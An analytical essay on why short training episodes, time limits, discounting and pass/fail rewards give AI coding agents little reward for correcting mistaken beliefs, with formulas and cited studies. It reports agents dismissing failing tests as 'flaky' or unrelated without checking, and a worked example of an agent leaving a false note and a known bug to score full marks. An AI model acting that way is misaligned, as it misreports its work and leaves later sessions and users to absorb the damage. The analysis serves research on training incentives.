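# Why short episodes and short evaluations under-reward agents that correct their mistaken beliefs

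## Episodes, scored windows and belief correction

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a language model, that works through a task by taking actions such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The score counts only what happens before the attempt ends. Tests of finished agents mostly work the same way. An agent that finds and fixes a mistaken belief spends time on it immediately, but much of the benefit may come after scoring has stopped.

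Suppose a coding agent is adding discount codes to an online shop. Near the end of the task, it runs the shop's tests, and one that checks order totals fails. The agent writes in its notes file that the test is "flaky", but the failure comes from a real bug in how the shop rounds prices. The agent's score depends only on the tests for discount codes, which pass, so it can finish the task with full marks. In the next session, an agent reads the notes, skips the test and builds refunds on top of the faulty totals. By the time somebody traces the wrong refunds to the bug, several sessions of work depend on those totals, and a repair that would have taken an hour takes days.

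Programmers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the code. An agent can reasonably guess that a failing test is flaky, although most failures are real. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), earlier research found that flaky failures made up 2–16% of all test failures in large software projects. Checking the guess can take many reruns. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) counts a test as flaky only when there is explicit evidence that it has both failed and passed, and one of its examples failed 44 times and passed 3 times on the same version of the code. If each run is independent, five reruns of that test would all fail about 72% of the time. An agent that stopped after those five failures might well abandon its correct guess that the test was flaky.

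Real agents often give this kind of explanation without checking it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, gave ten coding agents 73 tasks. Each task had the agent extend one software feature through 2 to 10 stages, building on its own earlier code. In 367 stages, the agent's last run of its own tests failed. In 321 of those, the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before, but it had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. These figures don't show how many of the other 298 explanations were wrong. Some may have been right, since stages that ended on a failing self-test still passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour 45.2% of the time, compared with 52.7% for stages that ended on a passing one.

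### Steps, reward and return

At each step in reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that is often zero. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. For language-model agents the natural step is a turn, which *AgentJet* (2026) defines as one request to the model and its response. An episode is one complete execution of a task, from a starting state to an end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods, gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns per episode, and an average of about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) in one software-engineering setup. The reward usually arrives once, at the end. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, a coding agent gets 1 if its patch passes the task's tests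 and 0 otherwise.

Training tries to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it for an episode of fixed maximum length as

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

Here *t* is the present step, *T* is the last step and *R* is the reward at each step. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a further 100 steps of delay reduce a reward to about 37% of its value, but at γ = 1 rewards aren't reduced by delay.

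A discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, but ending the episode at *T* excludes all rewards after *T*, whatever the value of γ. In the shop example, the days of repair fall after *T*, so the sum doesn't include them.

Tang and colleagues use GRPO, a common method in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training compares the rewards within the group. If every attempt succeeds, the rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to learning. Suppose eight attempts at the discount codes all pass, and in two of them the agent also finds and fixes the rounding bug. All eight earn 1, so training on that group does not make the agent more likely to fix the bug next time.

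### Termination and truncation

An episode can end because the task is over or because time has run out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a standard software library for reinforcement learning, calls the first termination and the second truncation. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure, while truncation happens when a time limit stops an episode that could have continued.

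The difference between termination and truncation affects what many algorithms learn, because they estimate the future reward from each state. They set that estimate to zero after a termination, but after a truncation they use their own estimate of what the agent would have gone on to earn. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a car race over a set number of laps. If the last lap terminates the episode, an agent loses no reward by crossing the line at a speed that would wreck the car a moment later. But if the last lap only truncates the episode, training favours driving as though the race continued, which makes the agent somewhat slower within the counted laps.

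Pardo and colleagues observed reckless behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot that they trained to cover ground in 300 time steps, with the remaining time as an input. The robot learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit. This "photo finish" gained distance but would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued. The fall lay outside the scored window, which is the period whose outcomes count towards a training reward or an evaluation score.

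Credit assignment, which works out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward, stops at the end of an episode under either kind of ending. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of software routines for this calculation, resets it at every episode's end so that nothing from the next episode affects it. When an episode is truncated, only the guess added at that point accounts for future rewards.

Trainers of language-model agents often handle truncation more crudely, and they have no settled convention for it. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), an attempt may last up to 50 turns. An attempt that exhausts its budget still counts towards the group's average reward, but training does not adjust the policy on its tokens. *SWE-Master* (2026) tested a similar scheme, which gives truncated attempts zero reward and leaves them out of the update. An earlier project had recommended this scheme for stability, but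 in *SWE-Master* it led to falling reward and eventual collapse, so the researchers reshaped the reward instead.

The episode terminates when the agent in the shop submits its work. A training algorithm that treats submission as a termination assigns the future a value of zero, even though the shop's code is about to go into use with the bug still in it.

### How long training, testing and use last

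The word "horizon" often refers to any of three lengths of time, all of which matter: the training episode, the evaluation window, and the time the agent's work stays in use afterward. The evaluation window may be longer or shorter than the training episode. Neither the trainers nor the testers choose how long the work stays in use.

These lengths can differ a good deal for the same agent. *QUEST* (2026) describes a research agent whose training runs stopped at 100 turns but which later handled more than 200 in operation. FeatureArc allows four hours for each stage and scores the code both after each stage and at the end of the whole feature. If the shop task were a FeatureArc stage, the agent's score for that stage would be final before the refund work began, but the test of the whole feature might still catch the bug.

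Time in use is the hardest to measure. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, note that benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, measure whether an agent can resolve an issue at the moment it generates the code. Maintenance comes later, and in one well-known analysis it made up around 70% of the total cost of software. Studies that follow agents' code after a project accepts it have covered periods from three days to a year, and their results differ on whether it lasts as long as human code. Some of the disagreement comes from how the data are analysed. For Devin, an autonomous coding agent, 15 of 22 ways of analysing the same data showed its code being modified sooner than human code, but only 3 did once the analysis accounted for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together. How work turns out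 in use is therefore hard to quantify even with the data available, which is probably partly why such outcomes are seldom included in a reward.

### The episode that training actually presses on

Calling something an episode does not settle how far ahead training pushes the agent to look. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates two meanings of the word. The "intuitive episode" is the unit that looks natural and at whose end the trainers give reward, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the span over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because consequences after 1 July never influenced an update. It may be far shorter, and establishing its length requires a close look at the training process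 and preferably an experiment.

In his example of a possible mismatch, an agent each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. The trainers call each day an episode. If training still teaches the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already run a small version of this. Their agent chooses at each step to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point now and takes away a full point at the next step, but the discount factor is 0, so the objective counts only the present step. An agent trained with a plain policy-gradient method, which directly strengthens actions that earned reward, defected as expected. With Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the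 time in 3 of 5 runs. This happened because the agent mostly repeated its previous action, so its estimate for cooperating came mainly from steps that followed cooperation, and those steps earned more reward.

Repairing the rounding bug is cooperative in this sense because it takes work in today's session and benefits a later one. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so the result in which the agent defected is the closer guide to how coding agents learn, but a two-action game with a one-parameter policy is weak evidence about language models. A short incentivized episode also does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Carlsmith stresses that a model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could still end up seeking gold coins for all time, so whether short episodes produce short-sighted agents needs separate evidence.

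### Belief, correction and carry-over

A belief here is a claim about the task or the world that the agent acts on. It may be in the agent's context (the text the model is currently working from), in its notes, or in the work it leaves behind. The definition assumes nothing about inner experience. In the shop, the agent wrote "flaky" and then stopped looking at the test. Stopping would have been enough evidence of the belief even if the agent had written nothing. Similarly, an agent that builds on its earlier code without comment is acting on the claim that the code works.

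Belief correction means replacing a mistaken belief with a more accurate one in response to evidence, and acting on the change. A record of the agent's actions can show both. Wang and colleagues label each dismissed test failure by whether a run on the starting code supports the dismissal, nothing verifies it, or the record contradicts it. For stages that follow a failed one, they also label whether the agent missed the earlier error, noticed it but left it, or repaired it. Three language models assigned the labels, and a human reviewer working blind agreed with them on 41 of 44 dismissals and 56 of 60 stages. Agents noticed an earlier error in only 50 stages, about one in twenty of those that followed a failure, and repaired it in 34. The other 16 do not count as corrections, because the agent noticed the error and built on it anyway. An agent makes a false correction when it gives up a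 belief that was right, for example by deciding that a flaky test has found a bug after the test fails five reruns by chance.

Carry-over is whatever lets a belief affect later work, such as memory files, code, documents or a continuing conversation. FeatureArc is designed to have a lot of it. Each agent works in one session and one workspace throughout, with no report of failed stages and no return to an earlier state. Agents passed the tests of a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage and 22.6% of the time after failing it. The gap is nearly as wide when agents are compared only on the same stage of the same task (72.6% against 29.0%). Some of that gap must reflect weaker agents failing both stages. But inherited errors also cause many of the later failures, since 72.9% of failed later stages were labelled as wholly or partly due to a defect from an earlier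 stage.

The problem arises only when something carries over after the task ends. If the shop's files, the notes and the conversation all vanished when the agent closed the task, the false note would mislead nobody and the bug would affect no refunds. A score taken at the close would include every consequence of the agent's work, and skipping the investigation would really have saved an hour. Much training resembles this case, since a reset returns the environment to an initial state before each episode. The agent loses nothing in such training by leaving its mistakes uncorrected, but the same habit would cause harm if the agent later worked in a repository where files persist.

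Carry-over is not enough to make a score wrong either. If the scoring tests had included order totals, the agent would have needed the repair to earn its reward, and the score would have reflected the repair's benefit despite the time limit. How large the later benefit must be to make a score wrong can be calculated, but the claim to be tested is that the scored window includes the work of correcting a mistaken belief and excludes much of the benefit.

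## When correcting a belief pays within the scored window

In the shop example, whether the failing test is worth investigating depends on how much later work relies on the order totals. One way to measure this is to count later uses of the belief. A use is any occasion after the check when somebody acts on the belief, such as when a session builds refunds on the totals.

### The break-even formula

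The calculation needs five quantities. The example values don't come from measurements of real agents. Reductions in reward are given as fractions of the reward for completing one task.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | probability that the belief is wrong | 0.3 |
| *q* | probability that the check finds the error, if there is one | 0.9 |
| *f* | probability that the agent drops the belief after the check, if the belief is right | 0.05 |
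| *d* | loss at each later use from an uncorrected error or a false correction | 0.2 |
| *c* | cost of the check, including the average cost of any repair | 0.1 |

Without a check, each later use loses *pd* on average, or 0.06. With a check, a later use can still go wrong in two ways. The belief may be wrong and the check may miss it, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or the belief may be right and the agent may drop it, which has probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Either mistake costs *d*. Subtracting the expected loss with the check from the expected loss without it gives the gain per later use:

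$$g = pd - \left[p(1-q)d + (1-p)fd\right] = pqd - (1-p)fd$$

In the example, *g* is 0.054 − 0.007 = 0.047.

Now let *N* be the number of uses left inside the scored window and *M* the number that come after it. The agent pays for the check once and gains *g* at each use, so

$$\text{scored value} = Ng - c \qquad\qquad \text{full value} = (N+M)g - c$$

The scored value breaks even when *N* equals *c*/*g*, about 2.1 here, so the check needs at least three uses within the window to raise the score. The table compares the two values when ten more uses follow the window.

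| Uses left in the window (*N*) | Scored value | Full value with *M* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | +0.370 |
| 1 | −0.053 | +0.417 |
| 2 | −0.006 | +0.464 |
| 3 | +0.041 | +0.511 |
| 10 | +0.370 | +0.840 |

The score is too low by *Mg*, or 0.47, in every row, but it has the wrong sign only in the first three. In general, a worthwhile check gets a negative score when *Ng* < *c* < (*N* + *M*)*g*. If the full value is negative too, the agent is right to skip the check and the short window does no harm.

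The formula applies the same loss to every use. In software, the loss may grow as more code depends on the error, which would widen the gap between the two values. The loss may also stop early if somebody else finds the error.

Discounting changes the break-even point as well. Suppose the uses never end, but each counts for γ times as much as the one before, starting with the first use after the check. The total gain is *g*(γ + γ² + …), which equals *g*γ/(1 − γ). This exceeds the cost only if

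$$\gamma > \frac{c}{c+g} = \frac{0.1}{0.147} \approx 0.68$$

This γ is the discount per use, but trainers usually set the discount per step. With a discount of 0.99 per step and 50 steps between uses, γ is about 0.61, and the check would not increase the agent's discounted return even in an endless episode.

### No uses left, and agents that change places

If no uses remain in the window, the scored value is −*c*, whatever the values of *p*, *q* and *f*. An agent that finds every error and never drops a right belief loses as much by checking as an agent whose check is worthless. Raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.006 for each use left in the window, so it adds nothing when none are left. Reward for checks at the very end of an episode therefore gives an agent no reason to get better at finding errors.

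This result depends on what counts as a use. If a grader reads the notes file and deducts marks for false claims, the grading is itself a use of the belief, and *N* is at least 1. A check can then raise the expected score even in the last minute of an episode, if the penalty is large enough. With the example's probabilities, the penalty for a false claim would have to exceed about 0.43 to make up for a check that itself takes 0.1 off the score.

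The number of uses in the window can also change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose one agent never checks, a second uses the careful check described above, and a third uses a quick check that lowers its score by 0.02, finds half of the errors and wrongly drops 10% of correct beliefs. The quick check gains 0.016 per use.

| Agent | *N* = 1 | *N* = 2 | *N* = 3 | *N* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
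| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick check | −0.004 | +0.012 | +0.028 | +0.140 |
| Careful check | −0.053 | −0.006 | +0.041 | +0.370 |

With one use left, the agent that never checks ranks first and the careful one last, but with three uses left the order is reversed. Two checking agents swap places when *N*, the number of uses left, passes the difference in what their checks subtract from the score divided by the difference in what they add per use. For the quick and careful checks, this is 0.08/0.031, or about 2.6. A developer who chose between these agents with a one-use test would pick the worst one for long-term work. The example is artificial, but researchers have measured a change of rank in experiments with LaMer, a method that trains agents across several attempts at a task.

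### The value of information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence before acting rather than ignore it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to Hosiasson's work of 1931 and to a note by Frank Ramsey that appeared decades after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

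The proof compares choosing now with choosing after a free experiment. Let the available acts be *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, and let the possible results of the experiment be *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on. If *U* is the utility of an act, then

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_i E[U(A_i)\mid e_k] \;\ge\; \max_i \sum_k P(e_k)\,E[U(A_i)\mid e_k]$$

On the left, the agent sees the result and then picks the best act for it. On the right, the agent commits to one act for all results, which is the same as choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the result can still pick the act it would have picked without seeing it. The left side is larger only if some possible result would change the choice.

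In the shop, the agent can keep the belief or drop it. Without evidence, keeping it is better, since the expected loss per use is 0.06, compared with 0.14 for dropping it. The check raises an alarm with probability 0.305. After an alarm, the belief is wrong with probability about 0.89, so the agent should drop it. If there is no alarm, that probability is about 0.04, so the agent should keep it. Choosing this way cuts the expected loss per use from 0.06 to 0.013, a reduction of 0.047, which is the same *g* as before.

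### False corrections

In the formula, *g* can be negative without contradicting Good's theorem, because the theorem assumes an agent that updates its probabilities correctly, and the formula's agent instead drops its belief after every alarm. In the example, *g* is negative once *f* exceeds about 0.39, and a check would then do harm even if it used no resources. Above that threshold, a belief that has set off an alarm is still more likely to be right than wrong, so an agent that updated correctly would ignore the alarm and lose nothing.

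False corrections therefore increase the number of uses a useful check needs to break even. At *f* = 0.3, the example needs nine uses instead of three. False corrections make a free check harmful only if the agent trusts the check more than it should.

This could easily happen when an agent reruns a flaky test. Suppose the earlier flaky test, which failed in 44 of 47 runs, would fail every time if there were a real bug. An agent that drops the flaky explanation after five failures in a row will find every real bug, but it will also drop the explanation when it is correct, with a probability *f* of about 0.72. If the chance of a real bug was 0.3 to begin with, five failures raise it only to about 0.37, so the agent should still think the test is flaky. A real bug becomes the likelier explanation only after 13 failures in a row. With the five-failure rule, the agent loses about 0.04 at every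 later use, before subtracting anything for the reruns.

The agent may also be unsure what a check showed, for instance because the test's log is garbled. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to such uncertain evidence, for an agent that updates by a rule called probability kinematics. So this uncertainty is not in itself a reason to refuse a free check, as long as the agent gives the evidence the right weight.

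### What a check can be worth at most

Most checks take time or other resources. Ronald Howard worked out what a decision-maker should pay for information in "Information Value Theory" (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96.

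Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal either the company's own cost or the rival bid. Learning the cost would raise the company's expected profit by only 1/96, but learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but information about the rival is worth much more because the company can use it to control whether it wins the contract. For the same reason, a correction loses value as the agent has fewer decisions left to improve.

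Learning both numbers is worth 29/96, slightly more than the two values added together. Some corrections are probably also worth more together than separately. Knowing that the shop's totals are wrong is of limited use until the agent also knows which function rounds the prices, so an episode that ends between the two discoveries may give little reward for the first.

No check can be worth more than perfect information, which in the shop is worth *pd*, or 0.06 per use. With one use left in the window, even a flawless check adds only 0.06, less than the 0.1 deducted for making it. With two uses left, a flawless check gains 0.02 overall, while the careful check still loses 0.006.

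Howard measured the value of information against the best choice available without it. The formula for *g* instead assumes that an agent without a check keeps its belief, which is the best choice only if *p* is at most 0.5. If *p* is higher, the agent would do better to drop the belief without checking. This could apply to many beliefs that a failing test is flaky. If only 2–16% of failing tests are flaky, as earlier research found in large projects, an agent that knows nothing else about a failure should treat it as real, at least where the two mistakes are about equally bad.

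Information worth having on average can still do harm in a single case. A 1967 sequel, which Howard and Matheson also reprint, calculates how often this happens to the bidding company. Learning its own cost leaves the company's profit unchanged with probability 19/32 and reduces it with probability 7/32. The loss usually arises because the company learns its cost is low, lowers its bid, and wins a contract it would have won at the higher price.

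The careful check in the shop has the same property. Even with ten uses left, checking lowers the agent's score in 73% of cases, because the agent finds no error or makes a false correction. In the other 27%, checking raises the score by 1.9, which is enough to make the average effect positive. A developer who watches only a few attempts could easily conclude that checking is a waste, but watching more would correct that impression. This would not help with a one-use window, because the true average effect of checking on the score within that window is −0.053.

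### How people and language models respond to the choices that remain

Psychologists have tested whether people consider how many chances they have left to use what they learn. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) used a game called the Horizon Task, in which a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. According to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, a later study with the same task, a game lasts 5 or 10 trials, and each machine's payouts vary around its average with a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenters dictate the first four choices, so the participant has either one free choice or six.

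In some games, three of those four choices are of one machine and only one is of the other. Suppose the familiar machine has averaged 45 points and the other has given 40. With one choice left, the participant should normally choose the familiar machine, because there will be no later choice in which to use anything learned from the other. With six choices left, trying the other machine may be worth a small expected loss, since it could turn out to be better and the participant could then choose it for the remaining five.

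Wilson and colleagues found that people explored more when more choices remained. They sought out the machine they knew less about, which the researchers call directed exploration, and their choices became more variable. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, a brain-stimulation study, measures directed exploration as the change in information seeking between the short and long games. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that comparing each person's behaviour across the two lengths matters because some people like or dislike unfamiliar options regardless of the game's length.

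This behaviour matches the formula, in which a check is worth more when *N* is larger, but it doesn't show that people neglect later benefits. The average payouts can change from game to game, so knowledge of a machine is of no use once the game ends. *M* is therefore zero, and exploring less in the short game is the right policy. To test whether a short scored window discourages useful learning, an experiment would need to let participants learn something that stays useful after scoring stops.

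Early tests of language models on the Horizon Task gave mixed results. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in 2023 that text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, did not show the human pattern of exploring first and exploiting later. In *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023) repeated the test with that model and two newer ones from OpenAI, varying the prompt and the randomness of the output. They measured regret, the difference in payout between the better machine and the one chosen.

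The original prompt had made the model name a machine immediately, before it could reason. The two newer models had lower regret when Loya and colleagues let them reason first. Rewording the prompt was enough to make even text-davinci-002 improve over the six rounds, as people do. When told to choose by average payout, gpt-3.5-turbo did better than people, but when told to pick the machine it had seen less often, it did worse than random choice.

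That last result shows how much reward an agent can lose by exploring without regard to what it stands to gain. The improvement over six rounds is weaker evidence that the models' choices depended on how many rounds were left. A model whose choices didn't depend on the length of the game would also tend to improve as it saw more payouts. Comparing the first free choice in short and long games would be a better test.

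Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, tested people and language models on a different game, Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements to discover new ones. In 500 trials, people discovered 42 elements on average. GPT-4o discovered 35 and two Llama 3.1 models discovered 25 and 9, but o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, discovered 177. The researchers also estimated how strongly each player favoured elements that open up many further combinations. o1 gave this more weight than people did, and the other models gave it almost none. Choosing an element for the combinations it allows later is similar to correcting a belief for its later benefits, although this experiment didn't vary the number of trials left. All of these models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

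### Corrections near the end of the window

Some corrections have a net benefit before the agent closes the task. If the rounding bug also broke the discount totals, and the agent noticed it with ten uses left, the check would score +0.37, enough to encourage it without a longer window. With fewer uses left, the agent may still have a reason to check too lightly. If two uses remain in the window and ten more follow, the quick check scores higher than the careful one (+0.012 against −0.006), but its value over all twelve uses is much lower (+0.172 against +0.464).

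If an error comes to light only after submission, correcting it doesn't change the first agent's score, because both the work and the benefit fall outside the first episode. The scored window therefore doesn't discourage the correction. If the agent that builds refunds finds the bug, the work of fixing it falls in that agent's episode, and the formula applies there with a new *N*. The first agent's score doesn't include the damage the bug did before it was found.

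An early check is also worth less if somebody would find the error later anyway, since *M* counts only the uses before then. Suppose one use remains in the window and somebody is sure to correct any mistake after one further use beyond it. The early check then has a full value of 2*g* − *c*, or −0.006, and the agent is right to skip it. But late repairs often cost more than early ones. The early check finds an error with probability 0.27, so it becomes worthwhile if the late repair costs at least 0.022 more than the early one, about a fifth of *c*. In the shop, where an hour's repair grew to days, the extra cost could easily be large enough.

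When a correction benefits only another agent, lengthening the episode may not help. If the first agent never returns to the order totals, another week would add no uses to its score. If the other agent uses them ten times, the check scores −0.1 but has a full value of +0.37. To close this gap, the reward would have to include the other agent's results. Whether it should include them depends on whose losses the developer means to count. The shop's owner pays for both sessions, so they would want the check. If a stranger bore the later losses, the owner might not count them, although they would be just as real.

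A free check raises the score when *g* is positive and at least one use remains in the scored window. With no uses left in the window, its scored value is exactly zero, even if the later benefit *Mg* is large. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the evidence can no longer change a choice that affects the score. Checking and skipping then earn the same reward, and any cost of checking makes skipping score higher. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a common view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem always involve a hidden cost of learning. Checks by language-model agents usually have such a cost. The failing test in the shop was free evidence because it appeared in a run that the agent was making anyway, but rerunning it takes turns, and reading the rounding code takes tokens and fills up the context.

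## How time costs inside an episode reward finishing early

The break-even formula uses a single number, *c*, for what an agent loses by making a check. In training, the scoring rules determine much of *c*, and a developer can change them without changing when the episode ends. Time penalties are therefore a separate problem from a window that closes too soon. A longer window may give the agent more chances to use a corrected belief, but the agent still loses reward for every turn it spends checking. Removing the time penalty stops that loss but doesn't give the agent more chances to use the belief.

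A discount at every step, a penalty on length, or a fixed limit on turns or tokens can favor agents that finish early. A pass/fail reward adds to this effect because further work can't increase the reward once the tests pass.

### The length tax

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, worked out exactly what an extra turn costs under discounting. They trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated world of apps in which a task might be to move a wake-up alarm and switch off the other alarms. Their method reruns the task's acceptance tests after every turn and rewards any rise in the fraction that pass. If all the tests pass at the end, the agent also gets a final reward *R* of 1. With *r* for the progress reward at each turn and *T* for the last turn, the return from turn *t* onward is

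$$G_t = \sum_{u=t}^{T} \gamma^{u-t} r_u + \gamma^{T-t} R$$

Suppose the agent adds one turn after turn *p*, and this turn changes nothing in the environment. It might read a file, for example. For any turn *t* up to *p*, the original return splits into the rewards that arrive by turn *p* and the discounted value *D* of everything that arrives later:

$$G_t = \sum_{u=t}^{p} \gamma^{u-t} r_u + D, \qquad D = \sum_{u=p+1}^{T} \gamma^{u-t} r_u + \gamma^{T-t} R$$

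The added turn doesn't affect the rewards up to turn *p*. Every reward in *D* now arrives one turn later, so the discount multiplies it by γ once more. The new return is the same sum plus γ*D*, and the loss is

$$G_t - G_t^{\text{new}} = D - \gamma D = (1-\gamma)D$$

Ma and colleagues call this loss a length tax. At γ = 0.95, each added turn reduces the value of future reward by 5%, and at γ = 1 there is no reduction. The reduction is the same whether the agent needlessly rereads a file or opens the one that contains the bug.

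Discounting compounds, so *k* extra turns multiply the later value by γ^*k*. If the agent in the shop has finished the discount codes and can earn 1 by submitting, two turns of checking at γ = 0.95 reduce that value by about 0.1, which is the value of *c* in the earlier example. At γ = 0.995, the agent could check for 21 turns with the same reduction.

A check can make up for the reward lost to delay if it makes the agent more likely to pass. A check that takes *k* turns and raises the chance of passing from *s* to *s*′ increases the expected reward if γ^*k* *s*′ is greater than *s*. For an agent with a 60% chance of passing, a five-turn check has to raise that chance above about 78% at γ = 0.95, but about 62% is enough at γ = 0.995. So a discount discourages checks that only slightly improve the agent's chance of passing.

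### What discounting did to trained agents

Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open family of language models, with γ = 1 and with γ = 0.95. The discount lowered the share of tasks completed by about 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 10 for the 9-billion one and 13 for the 35-billion one. The 3-point difference is weak evidence, because each figure averages only three training runs and results at γ = 0.95 varied by several points between runs. The two larger differences are more convincing.

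The discount also made the agents quicker. Compared with agents trained by ordinary GRPO, those trained at γ = 0.95 took 9% fewer turns at the smallest size and 20% fewer at the middle size. The middle model's results show where the lost turns mattered:

| Task difficulty | Turns at γ = 1 | Turns at γ = 0.95 | Success at γ = 1 | Success at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
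| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

With discounting, the agent took about seven fewer turns on hard tasks and succeeded half as often. Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed steps the tasks required. They didn't sort turns by purpose, so the missing turns may have been a mix of checks and ordinary work. But these losses occurred inside the scored window, where the agent's own reward depended on the missing work. An agent has even less reason to use turns on a correction when its reward doesn't count the benefit.

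*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a much milder discount, with a much milder effect, to train an agent to answer hard questions by searching the web. The paper chose γ = 0.995 to favour efficiency, because every search costs money and delays the answer. In its example, one attempt reaches the right answer in 5 steps and another in 20. The third step earns 0.990 in the short attempt and 0.918 in the long one.

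The agent trained with the discount averaged 18.04 turns, 5.7% fewer than the 19.13 of an agent trained without it. The shorter searches didn't visibly reduce accuracy, which averaged 49.1% over six benchmarks, against 48.3% without the discount. Both agents took more turns than the model they started from, which had learned from example searches and averaged 16.45, so the discount limited the increase in search length but didn't prevent it.

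The effect of a mild discount also depends on how the algorithm rescales rewards. Chen and colleagues subtract the average reward of a group of attempts and divide by the standard deviation. If every attempt in the group succeeds, the rewards differ only because of the discount, and the division enlarges those differences to the usual size however close γ is to 1. A discount of 0.995 pushes the agent strongly toward finishing early in these groups, but only weakly in groups that include failures.

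Many developers train agents without any discount. GRPO and two related methods, RLOO and DAPO, give every turn of an attempt the same credit, however long the attempt is. Ma and colleagues also use no discount (γ = 1), and they cite two earlier works that argue against combining a lower γ with training by group comparison. For these agents, an extra turn doesn't reduce the reward until the attempt reaches a limit, which was 50 turns in AppWorld.

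### Length penalties and hard limits

A length penalty subtracts from the reward for each turn or token the agent uses. If passing earns 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per turn, a six-turn check raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 0.06. Discounting also favors finishing early, but it leaves a failed attempt's reward of zero unchanged. If the length penalty applies to every attempt, a failure after 50 turns scores −0.50 and a failure after 5 turns scores −0.05, so the agent gains by failing quickly.

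An agent with a 30% chance of passing after 50 turns would then expect a reward of −0.2 from trying and about −0.01 from giving up in the first turn. Under plain GRPO, a group in which every attempt fails gives no training signal. With the penalty, such a group would train the agent to stop sooner. Applying the penalty only to successful attempts avoids this, but it still favours the success with the fewest checks.

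Length penalties are more common in training for mathematical reasoning, where models often keep thinking long after they have an answer. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) credits this work with cutting unnecessary reasoning but reports that models trained under strict length constraints struggle on kinds of task that their training didn't include. A model that has learned how long its training problems usually take could easily stop too soon on a problem that needs more checking than usual.

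Under a hard limit, extra turns don't affect the reward until they leave the agent too few to finish. If the agent has eight turns left and needs five, it can check something for three turns and still earn the full reward, but a four-turn check would lose all of it. Agents seldom know how many turns the remaining work will take, so each turn of checking adds some risk of running out, and the risk grows towards the end. Correcting an error that is discovered late, like the failing test in the shop, is therefore the riskiest. Token limits work in the same way, and an agent can reach them before it runs out of turns. The AppWorld agents could use up to 2,048 tokens in a turn but at most 32,768 in a whole attempt, so an agent that used the maximum every turn would run out after 16 turns.

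Chen and colleagues set their training limit at 32 rounds partly to save compute and partly to push the agent to search concisely. When they raised the limit to 2,048 rounds after training, accuracy on a set of hard browsing questions rose from 15.2% to either 42.5% or 50.1%; the paper reports both figures. The agent used about 80 rounds on average, so it was stopping on its own well before the new limit. Experiments that vary the limit during training are a better test of how the limit affects what an agent learns.

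### When the tests have nothing more to give

A pass/fail reward doesn't charge for time, but once the tests pass, even a tiny cost of time favours submitting over looking again.

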